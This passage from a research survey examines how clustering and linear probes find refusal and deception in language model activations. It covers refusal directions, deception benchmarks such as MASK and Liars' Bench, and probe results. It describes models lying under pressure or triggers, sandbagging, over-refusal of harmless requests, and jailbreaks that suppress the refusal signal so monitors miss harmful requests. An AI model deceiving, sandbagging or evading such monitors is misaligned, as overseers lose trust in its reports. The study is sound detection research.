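With up to five clusters, the error is lower if the deceptive replies share a cluster with honest ones. In the five-cluster solution, they make up 20 of the 216 replies in the middle cluster. A researcher who read ten of those replies would find about one deceptive reply on average, and might well label the cluster "medium-length replies". With six clusters, the deceptive replies have their own cluster, but the honest replies are split into five, although no gaps separate them. If only five of the 1,000 replies were deceptive, giving them their own cluster would take nine clusters.

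*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates the same problem with one large group and two small ones. K-means with three clusters, the true number, did not recover the groups. With six clusters, it found both small groups but split the large one into four. The proposed remedy is to start with too many clusters and merge those that seem to belong together. For deception, this would help only if the merging step kept the deceptive replies separate from the honest ones.

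Other clustering rules make different mistakes. According to *Clustering* (2018), k-means can split a dense cloud of points and group some of them with distant ones. Single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, keeps neighbouring points together and tolerates clusters of very different sizes. However, it can also put very distant points in the same cluster if a chain of neighbours connects them.

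### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A rule that worked out the right clusters from the distances alone would spare researchers the choice of a number. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can meet three conditions that seem reasonable for this purpose:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
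- *Richness*: for every possible way of grouping the points, there are some distances for which the rule produces that grouping.
- *Consistency*: the clusters stay the same if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.

Suppose a rule meets all three conditions. By richness, the rule puts all the points in one cluster for some set of distances, A, and puts each point in its own cluster for another set, B. If we shrink all the distances in B by the same factor until each is smaller than the corresponding distance in A, each point must still be in its own cluster, by scale-invariance. But we could also get these distances by starting from A and moving the points in its single cluster closer together. By consistency, all the points must then be in one cluster, which is a contradiction.

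Single linkage has to give up a different property depending on when it stops merging clusters. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it loses richness. If it stops once the remaining clusters are more than a fixed distance apart, it loses scale-invariance. If that cutoff is a fixed share of the largest distance in the data, it loses consistency. In all three cases, a researcher has to choose a number that controls how fine the clusters are.

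K-means with a fixed k also lacks richness, and it can break consistency. If it has found one large cluster and one small one, and the members of the large cluster then move together into two tight clumps, k-means with k = 2 may separate the clumps and merge the small cluster into one of them. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) finds that k-means is stable under changes of this kind when the clusters are similar in size and have large enough gaps between them. A rare kind of reply would not meet the size condition because its cluster would be much smaller than the others.

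Some researchers doubt that the three conditions are the right ones. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes that consistency contradicts itself in a Euclidean space with a fixed number of dimensions, where k-means normally operates. Some rules can also meet weaker versions of all the conditions, for example if clusters may split further when their members move closer together and the rule need not be able to put every point in its own cluster. The theorem also does not imply that small groups will disappear, since a rule could violate one of the conditions and still separate deceptive replies well. Evidence about group size has to come from particular methods.

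### The resolution limit in networks

The best-known result on group size comes from *community detection*, which looks for groups of closely connected nodes in a network. Researchers can apply it to activations by linking each one to its nearest neighbours. A common method searches for the grouping with the highest *modularity*:

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

Here L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number of links inside group s, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links it has. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if the links were random but every node kept its degree.

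Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that modularity can miss obvious groups. In their example, 30 groups of five nodes form a ring. Every node links to every other node in its group, making the group a *clique*, and a single link connects each clique to the next. Each clique contains 10 links, so the network has 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 links. The degrees in each clique add up to 22, because each internal link counts twice and its two links to neighbouring cliques count once each.

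If each clique is its own group, the modularity is

30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876

Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 15 groups, each with 21 internal links and a total degree of 44:

15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888

The merged grouping scores higher, so a method that maximises modularity would not report the cliques separately. Merging two neighbouring cliques raises the score because they share one link, more than the 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 expected on average in a random network.

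In a ring of n cliques with m nodes each, where a single link joins each clique to the next, merging neighboring cliques in pairs raises modularity whenever n is greater than m(m − 1) + 2, which is 22 for cliques of five. In a ring of 20 such cliques, the expected number of links between two neighbors is 1.1, more than the one they share, so modularity is higher when they stay separate. Adding cliques elsewhere in the ring can therefore cause a clique to be merged with its neighbor, even though its own links stay the same.

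Fortunato and Barthélemy give a second example with four cliques, two with 20 nodes and two with five. The grouping with the highest modularity keeps the large cliques separate but merges the small ones. This matters in practice because groups in real networks usually vary a lot in size, as *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes.

### When large groups split before small ones appear

An adjustable version of modularity multiplies the second term by a number γ, and a higher γ produces smaller groups. Xiang and Hu (2011) showed in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* that the large groups may have broken up by the time γ is high enough for the small groups to appear.

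Suppose two small groups, each with total degree d, are joined by a single link. Suppose also that a large group with total degree D has few links to the rest of the network. If L is the size of the whole network, the small groups separate once γ exceeds 2L/d², and the large group breaks up at a γ of about 2L/D. One value of γ can therefore show both kinds of group correctly only if d² is greater than D. L cancels out, so this condition depends only on the sizes of the groups.

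Xiang and Hu tested this on rings with 12 small cliques of six nodes each and six large cliques. Each small clique had a total degree of 32, and 32² is 1,024. When the large cliques had 16 nodes each, each large clique had a total degree of 242, below 1,024, and a range of γ values recovered all 18 cliques. When they had 48 nodes each, the total degree of each was 2,258, above 1,024, and no γ value recovered all 18. By the time γ was high enough to separate the small cliques, each large one had split into single nodes, leaving 300 groups.

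In *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) reached the same conclusion using more realistic networks, whose groups varied widely in size. In some of these, no setting recovered the true groups, although other methods found them easily. They suspect that the problem affects any method that optimises one score for a whole dataset, but their evidence comes only from networks.

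### What carries over to k-means

The resolution limit comes from comparing a network with a random one, so it does not apply to k-means, which makes no such comparison. Data elsewhere can still hide a small group in k-means, because all the groups share a fixed number of clusters.

Xiang and Hu's finding applies to k-means in a weaker form. In the example with honest replies along a line, k-means also divided the large group before it separated the small one. But modularity with a high γ can split even a clique, which is as tightly connected as a group can be. Splitting a group whose members are close together barely improves the k-means objective. If all 980 honest replies had nearly the same activation, two clusters would isolate the deceptive ones. Real replies cover many subjects and styles, so the honest ones will usually be spread out.

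One way around the trade-off is to judge each group locally. *Towards Spectroscopy* does this for Pythia-14M, a very small language model, using *conductance*. This is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead out of the group, so it does not depend on the size of distant groups. The clustered data were measurements of how parts of the model respond when a particular piece of text gets more weight in the training data, rather than activations. The method found 510 clusters, about half of which matched latents in an SAE for a slightly larger model. The clusters mostly concern grammar, code and mathematics, and examples include the opening words of sentences and the exponent 2.

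### Clusters of activations in language models

Researchers who cluster language model activations have rarely tested deception or refusal. Apart from work that clusters refusal directions, most studies use general text or ordinary tasks, so they can show how the methods behave but not whether those methods would find a safety-relevant group.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combined clusters with directions. They modelled an activation x as

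x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre of region k, Wₖ holds a few directions that apply only inside that region, z says how far x lies along each of them, and ε is noise. The method starts from k-means centres and then adjusts the centres and directions together. In the main experiments, each region had ten directions, and the models had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, fitted to 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B.

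A region's centre often represented a broad theme, and the directions within the region represented narrower ones. One region in Llama covered genres of fiction. Its centre promoted words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance", while separate directions promoted words for fantasy, for television, and for detective and spy stories. Another region covered the word "National", with separate directions for sports leagues and for committees.

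Increasing the number of regions made them narrower, but the effect varied by model. In Gemma, a larger share of regions covered particular words, whereas in Llama most regions remained broad even when there were 32,000. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to how narrow they are. Broad concepts such as emotion also spanned several regions, including separate ones for happiness and surprise. When Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one.

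Internal directions could reveal a group too small to have its own region. In the five-cluster solution described earlier, the deceptive replies lie to one side of the honest ones in their cluster, so a direction inside the cluster could separate them. One of the team's tests on Gemma shows that such directions can hold information the centres lack. With the directions removed, the method could still locate where the model represents a city's continent, language and country, but its score on a task about which answer position the model picks in a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39%.

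It is less clear that this would work for a rare concept. With only ten directions per region, training would tend to use them for the largest differences, which may have nothing to do with deception. Shafran and colleagues also warn that the method may assign an unusual activation to the nearest region even if no region fits it well. Adding regions can improve coverage of the training text but doesn't guarantee a good fit for activations the text never produced.

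Clustering methods also differ in whether they assign every point to a cluster. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasons while moving through a small grid to reach a goal. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and clustered a sample of 25,000 sentences. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves other points unassigned, produced better-separated clusters but labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The researchers therefore used k-means with 12 clusters, which assigned every sentence.

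Some of these clusters were informative. One contained 14.0% of the sentences where the model settled on its next move, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the reasoning. However, the clusters only weakly matched human-readable categories such as "reading the grid" and "solving". The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. A researcher looking for deceptive sentences could miss them with either method. K-means might put them in a large cluster with other sentences, while HDBSCAN might discard them as noise unless they were numerous and similar enough to form a dense region.

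### Clusters of SAE latents

Clustering can also make a decomposition coarser. If a large dictionary has split deception into several latents, grouping related latents might recover the broad concept.

The clusters depend on how similarity between latents is measured. In the earlier absorption example, the latents for lying about identity, inventing sources and hiding faults never fired on the same reply, so a method that groups latents by how often they fire together would have no direct basis for joining them. It might instead group the latent for inventing sources with latents for academic writing. Comparing the directions of the three deception latents would be more useful, because each contains the general deception direction. If the three special cases are perpendicular to one another, any two of these latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

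Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 latents from a Gemma 2 2B SAE by how often they fired in the same 256-token stretch of text. With two clusters, one covered code and mathematics and the other English text. Adding a third cluster mainly split the English latents into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for long scientific papers. Clusters this coarse separate latents by type of document, so a handful of deception latents would not appear as a distinct group.

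Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used much finer clusters and came closer to testing a safety concept. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from *preference data* (pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better). They grouped latents because single ones can be too narrow to describe a behaviour. One set of clusters grouped latents that fired on the same prompts, and another grouped latents whose difference between the preferred and the rejected reply varied in the same way across the data.

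For each pair of clusters, they compared that difference on the prompts that best matched the prompt cluster with the difference on all other prompts. If refusal latents fire more on preferred replies across the whole dataset, the data may reward refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones. Looking at each prompt cluster separately can show which.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B. A related analysis that started from clusters of latents in the replies indicated that some of the data rewarded answering unsafe requests. When they then trained the model on the data, its score on a safety test fell. In one case, it largely complied with an unsafe request it had previously refused, adding only disclaimers. Clusters of latents can therefore reveal a change in refusal before training causes it, but the researchers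 did not establish how coarse the clusters could become before they no longer revealed it.

The predictions were less accurate for small groups of prompts. The analysis based on replies accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed after training, while the one based on prompt clusters accounted for 58%. Bhalla and colleagues think this is partly because a prompt cluster often covered only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

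## Refusal as one direction or many

Researchers first described refusal as a single direction and have since found several, which makes it a good example of how labels determine a direction's granularity.

### The single direction of 2024

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

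The experiment doesn't show that these models have a single mechanism for refusal, because one direction can control a behaviour even if other directions control it too. Arditi and colleagues also cautioned that the direction might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal. Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers can't separate these possibilities, because the two groups differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses.

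### What pooling does to a direction

The refusal direction is a difference of means, so it depends on the mix of requests in the average. Suppose the refused requests fall into several categories. Let w_c be the share of category c, μ_c its average activation, and μ₀ the average activation on answered requests. Because the shares add up to 1,

Σ w_c μ_c − μ₀ = Σ w_c (μ_c − μ₀)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the directions that the researcher would have found for each category separately.

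Suppose a model refuses harmful requests along one direction and questions about its own instructions along another. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.28. If each category supplies half the examples, the pooled direction points along the sum of the two. The sum has length √(2 + 2 × 0.28) = 1.6, and its dot product with each direction is 1.28, so its cosine similarity with each is 0.80. A researcher who saw only the pooled direction would find that it matched both kinds of refusal well and might never suspect that there were two directions.

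If nine in ten examples are harmful requests, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for harmful requests and 0.38 with the direction for refusing to reveal instructions. A monitor that reads activations along the pooled direction would register a refusal to reveal instructions at 0.38 of its strength, and would miss it if the alarm threshold were 0.5. Changing the mix of examples changes the pooled direction even though the model stays the same.

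Pooling can hide more than two categories. If 11 categories contribute equal shares of the pooled data, and their directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.74 with each.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusal into narrower categories. They assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline, or tends to decline by mistake, and sorted them into four groups.

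| Reason for declining | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | Two general safety sets, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give |
| Limits on what the model can do | Unsupported tasks, requests that treat the model as a human |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, indeterminate requests |
| No good reason (over-refusal) | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |

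For each set, they subtracted the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts in the set. Repeating this with other prompts from the same category gave nearly the same direction, with average cosines of at least 0.95. The choice of prompts within a category therefore seems to matter little, although some categories had so few prompts that the repeats shared some of them.

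The directions for different categories were much less alike. Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In their full results for Gemma 2 9B, 18 of the 55 pairs of directions fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

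Hierarchical clustering of the 11 directions produced two main groups, one with the safety and over-refusal sets and the other with the sets about capability and missing information. Averaging the published cosines within and between the groups shows how distinct they are.

| Pairs of directions | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the safety group | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both in the capability and missing-information group | 6 | 0.64 |
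| One in each group | 28 | 0.42 |

The same model can therefore appear to have one refusal direction, two or eleven, depending on how finely a researcher divides the prompts. A standard measure of cluster quality was best with two clusters. With three or more, two versions of the clustering method grouped over-refusal differently.

The cosines are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 sets shared a pool of benign prompts. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and the benign pool are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the benign average to the two refusal averages meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common.

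The source of the prompts probably matters too. One general safety set came from the dataset CoCoNot, which also supplied all the sets on capability and missing information. The direction for this safety set had an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for those sets. The other general safety set came from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the benign pool, and its direction had an average cosine of 0.24 with the same directions. Both sets concern safety, so some of this gap may reflect how the two datasets phrase their prompts.

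Finally, some of the variety comes from a broad definition of refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 450 of a model's responses as refusals or not and disagreed on about 11%. In one disputed case, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what kind of food the friend liked. Researchers who count such replies as refusals will probably find more kinds of refusal than those who count only replies to dangerous requests.

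### Comparing refusals on the same topic

A direction for refusing hate speech could partly represent hate speech as a topic. Joad and colleagues checked for this by sorting their prompts into 18 topics. Every set of prompts covered many topics, and the largest topic, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of all prompts. Topic could therefore explain some of the differences between sets, but not all of them.

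Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing while keeping the topic the same. After they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities and recomputed the direction, steering with it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three were meant to produce more safety-style refusals and raised their number from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. The other two had no measurable effect. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites clearly supports this.

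Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared refusals due to a lack of knowledge with refusals due to safety, using 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. For example, a request for a fictional person's phone number calls for a knowledge refusal, while a request for a real person's private number calls for a safety refusal. Each refusal prompt had its own control, a minimally edited version that the model could properly answer.

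Subtracting each control from its partner removes most of the topic and format. It also avoids the problem of a shared benign pool, because the two kinds of refusal have different controls. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models (versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with and without extra refusal training). If the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common, the cosine should be close to 0.

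Son and colleagues also split each direction, which has length 1, into a part common to both and a part specific to one type. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This adds no new evidence, because it follows from the cosine between the two directions, c. The common direction lies halfway between them, so the common part of each has length √((1 + c)/2). Even the two directions in the pooling example, with a cosine of 0.28, have a common part of length 0.80. The part specific to each type, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39, is easier to overlook but still substantial.

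These directions are much more alike than those of the two groups in Gemma, where the average cosine between groups was 0.42. Differences in topic and wording may therefore have made refusals look more varied than they are. The comparison is rough, because Son and colleagues report the cosine at whichever layer it was highest and kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

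Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse, a difference the cosine does not show. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The knowledge probe might work by detecting invented names, which would not help it recognise a request for a real person's private details. A researcher who labelled only knowledge refusals could therefore end up with a detector that misses most safety refusals.

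### Whether a model refuses and how

The differences between the two types appeared mainly in later layers, so Son and colleagues suggest that models first commit to refusing and then specify the reason. Steering experiments also separate the decision to refuse from the form it takes.

Joad and colleagues added each of their 11 directions to a model's activations and tested the steered model on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the model would refuse half of each kind without steering. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused between 92% and 100% of the harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model behaved similarly, with some exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed how often Qwen refused.

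From these results, they argue that all the directions act like a single control for how readily the model refuses. However, once a model refuses almost everything, any two directions that can cause refusal will look the same. At 60% of the highest strength, the safety and over-refusal directions made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of the benign prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47% to 71%. Even these figures need caution, because the same table puts over-refusal at 20% to 29% at the lowest strength, although it should start at 50% and rise. The results are good evidence that all the directions can increase refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so with the same side effects.

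The direction more clearly affected how the model refused. In one example, the model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. The directions for safety sets produced replies about law and morality.

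Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the replies to 25 harmful prompts for each direction. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human always produced refusals that cited the model's limits, and the direction for help with crimes produced refusals that cited safety in 88% of cases. In Llama and Qwen, however, the first direction most often produced refusals that cited safety.

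Removing a direction also suggests that refusal has several components. Joad and colleagues tested three models on prompts that Gemma had originally refused, some of which Llama and Qwen may never have refused. After they removed a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety or over-refusal set, but still refused between 34% and 45% in the other four sets. They summarise the remaining refusals across models as roughly 30% to 50%, although Llama and Qwen fell well below that on some sets.

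The size of this effect is uncertain even for Gemma. In a separate test in the same paper, removing the direction computed from one of the general safety sets changed fewer than 2% of Gemma's refusals. Directions computed from a mixture of sets had much broader effects on average, but the results varied widely with the prompts in the mixture. Such variation is expected from the pooling arithmetic if refusal has several components, because each mixture weights them differently.

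Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested more directly whether the decision to refuse is separate from the form the refusal takes. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as requests to reveal its safety guidelines. They could change how Gemma 2 9B refused without having to make it refuse, because it already refuses or deflects such questions.

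When the researchers added the direction for harmful requests, Gemma still declined more than 80% of the questions about itself, but it began to talk about danger and illegality. The rate of such language rose from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens, whereas with random directions of the same strength it was between 1.1 and 2.2. Asked for the text of its safety guidelines, the model said that it would not provide information that could harm others. Some of the increase came from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the researchers counted as safety language. In the reverse experiment, adding the direction for questions about the model had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.2 to 2.8.

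The geometry in this study is weaker evidence. Khindkar and Povarova used a linear classifier to find a direction for each category and report a cosine of 0.25 between them, or 0.28 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. But they had only ten prompts per category, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. They also computed the direction for harmful requests as a difference of means over the same prompts, and its cosine with the classifier's direction was only 0.68. They take this as a sign that the difference of means combines several components, but with so few prompts, the direction may also depend heavily on the method.

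Together, these experiments suggest that the right number of refusal directions depends on the question. A single direction can largely predict or control whether a model declines a request, but it leaves out the differences needed to explain why the model declined or how it worded the refusal.

### The same latents in different amounts

If refusal has both common and specific parts, a sparse dictionary might show them as separate latents. Joad and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma with 16,384 latents. For each of their 11 sets, they ranked the latents by how much more often each one fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered.

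Joad and colleagues then compared the top 1,000 latents from each set. At the layer they used for steering, any two of the 11 lists shared between 767 and 977 latents. They call the latents on every list a shared core and the rest a tail that reflects particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the average of the ten highest-ranked latents from any set generally made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds, as steering with whole directions had.

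The same latents can produce different directions if they are combined in different amounts. If one category combines two latents with perpendicular directions in amounts of 3 and 1, and another combines them in amounts of 1 and 3, the resulting directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A researcher who looked only at which latents fired would see one kind of refusal and miss the difference in direction.

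The core may be smaller than these counts imply. The sets for over-refusal and incomplete requests shared 849 of their top 1,000 latents, although the two categories' directions were almost perpendicular. Khindkar and Povarova used an SAE of the same size at the same layer of Gemma and report that only about 91 latents fire at a time. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many latents that rarely fire on these prompts and have little to do with refusal. Comparing much shorter lists would be a stricter test of how much the categories share.

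The labels given to latents also depended on the prompts. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent from the 20 prompts that activated it most. When the prompts came from all the datasets, GPT-4 described one latent as responding to requests with missing input or external content. When they were all about crimes, it described the same latent as responding to requests for malware and for exposing people's private information. When they were all unsupported tasks, it described the latent as responding to requests to translate or transcribe attached media. A researcher who studied only the prompts about crime would have reported a safety latent, and might not have learned that it also fires on harmless requests to transcribe a recording.

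### Cones of refusal directions

Splitting the label is not the only way to find more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, kept harmful requests in a single category and searched for directions by their effect on the model's behaviour. They found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a *cone*, which consists of every combination

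λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the amounts λ is negative. In a two-dimensional cone, b₁ controls refusal, b₂ controls refusal, and so does any direction between them.

Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which showed that one direction was enough to control refusal but did not show that it was the only one. Two research teams could therefore find quite different refusal directions in the same model and both be right.

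The researchers chose the number of dimensions before each search, and as they increased it, more of the directions in the cone had little effect. "Up to five" therefore depends on how much weakening one accepts before deciding that a cone no longer controls refusal. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

A model can have several refusal directions without having several refusal mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. This can happen because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, and that computation can mix directions that were separate in earlier layers. A low cosine similarity between two category directions is therefore weak evidence that the model handles those categories separately.

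They next searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way at any layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms, though the effect weakened as they added more directions. They also trained every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

### Harmful requests that the model accepts

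To find out whether the refusal direction represents refusal or harm, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, both of which the usual dataset leaves out.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests, including both refused and answered requests of each kind. They read the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for other answered requests. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests at first, then closer to other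 refused requests. A researcher who reads only one of these tokens could therefore find harmfulness and miss refusal, or the reverse.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, the model tended to switch its answer to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally kept answering "No" when they added the refusal direction.

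The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The "No" answers are harder to interpret, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction may have left the judgement unchanged, or it may just have made "No" more likely.

Joad and colleagues computed two directions in Gemma, one in the usual way, by contrasting harmful requests that were refused with benign ones that were answered, and the other by contrasting benign requests that were refused with benign ones that were answered. The two should be similar if they capture the same refusal component, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.10. The second direction was based on far fewer refusals and was less stable. Still, the usual "refusal direction" may contain a good deal of harmfulness, even at the token just before the reply, where Zhao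 and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A monitor that reads the refusal direction could miss a harmful request that a monitor reading the harmfulness direction would catch. *HARC* (2026) links the two directions through finetuning, so that recognising harm is more likely to lead to a refusal.

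## Deception as one concept or many kinds

Deception is often harder to recognise from the text than refusal, because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as deception before they measure anything, and that decision can change a detector's score even when the detector and the model stay the same. Of the 100 bad replies about the laptop, 60 denied the battery fault and 40 left it out. A probe that catches every denial and no omissions has a recall of 1 if "deception" means only lying, but 0.6 if it also includes omission.

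### What the test sets count as deception

Five categories are easy to confuse. A *false statement* is untrue, whatever the model believes. A *lie* contradicts what the model believes. *Intent to deceive* is the aim of making someone believe something false. *Concealment* is hiding or leaving out something true. In *role-play*, the model writes the words of a character.

Many of the examples in recent work come from two benchmarks. One is *The MASK Benchmark*, in which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. To find out what a model believes, they ask it three times, in neutral terms, about a fact such as the US poverty rate. They then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer. They designed these situations to imply intent, so they don't check each reply for it.

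The other benchmark, Liars' Bench, leaves intent out of its definition of a lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark defines a lie as an assertion of something the model believes to be false, and the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. The benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models.

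| Category | Borderline case | How a benchmark treats it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A model gives a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training data ended | Neither benchmark counts it as a lie, because it contradicts no belief |
| Lie | Training has made a model answer falsely whenever a trigger appears | Liars' Bench counts the answer as a lie |
| Intent to deceive | A user says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, so the model picks a wrong one and tells the user it did so on purpose | An early version of one Liars' Bench set counts the wrong answer as a lie |
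| Concealment | A model that knows the battery is faulty praises the screen | MASK counts the reply as evasion, not as a lie |
| Role-play | A model playing a secret service agent assures the President that a breached facility is secure | MASK counts the reply as a lie |

The online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that omissions can still manipulate what a user believes, and leaves measuring them to future work.

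Intent is especially hard to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They contrast it with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that answers falsely after a trigger may not be trying to mislead anyone. Training may even have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right.

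Another doubt is whether a model that appears to deceive is only role-playing. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the secret service scenario, it wrote stage directions between the lines of dialogue, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers. A detector of strategic deception might be right not to flag such a reply, but MASK would count this as a miss.

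Ren and colleagues have some evidence that models recognise these replies as lies. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answer agreed with their label in 83.6% of the clear cases. But this agreement doesn't establish an intent to deceive, since an actor could admit that a line was untrue without having meant to fool the audience.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was honest, although false.

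### Sixteen kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether dividing deception into narrower kinds makes it easier to detect. They used the instruction-pair probes described earlier, which learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. For the general probe, one instruction was to pretend to be an honest person, and the other was to pretend to be a deceptive one.

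To build narrower probes, they took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy and had a Claude model write a pair of instructions for each. The "white lie" pair contrasts telling the plain truth with telling a pleasant falsehood to spare someone's feelings. The "concealment" pair contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding it.

The researchers then ran the probes on replies that Gemma 2 9B had written for ten test sets. Five came from MASK and three from Liars' Bench. The other two covered *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and fictional scenarios that reward lying. The general probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on small samples from three of the sets, reached 0.721. When they picked the best of the 16 narrow probes separately for each set, the mean rose to 0.797.

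| Test set | General probe | Best narrow probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
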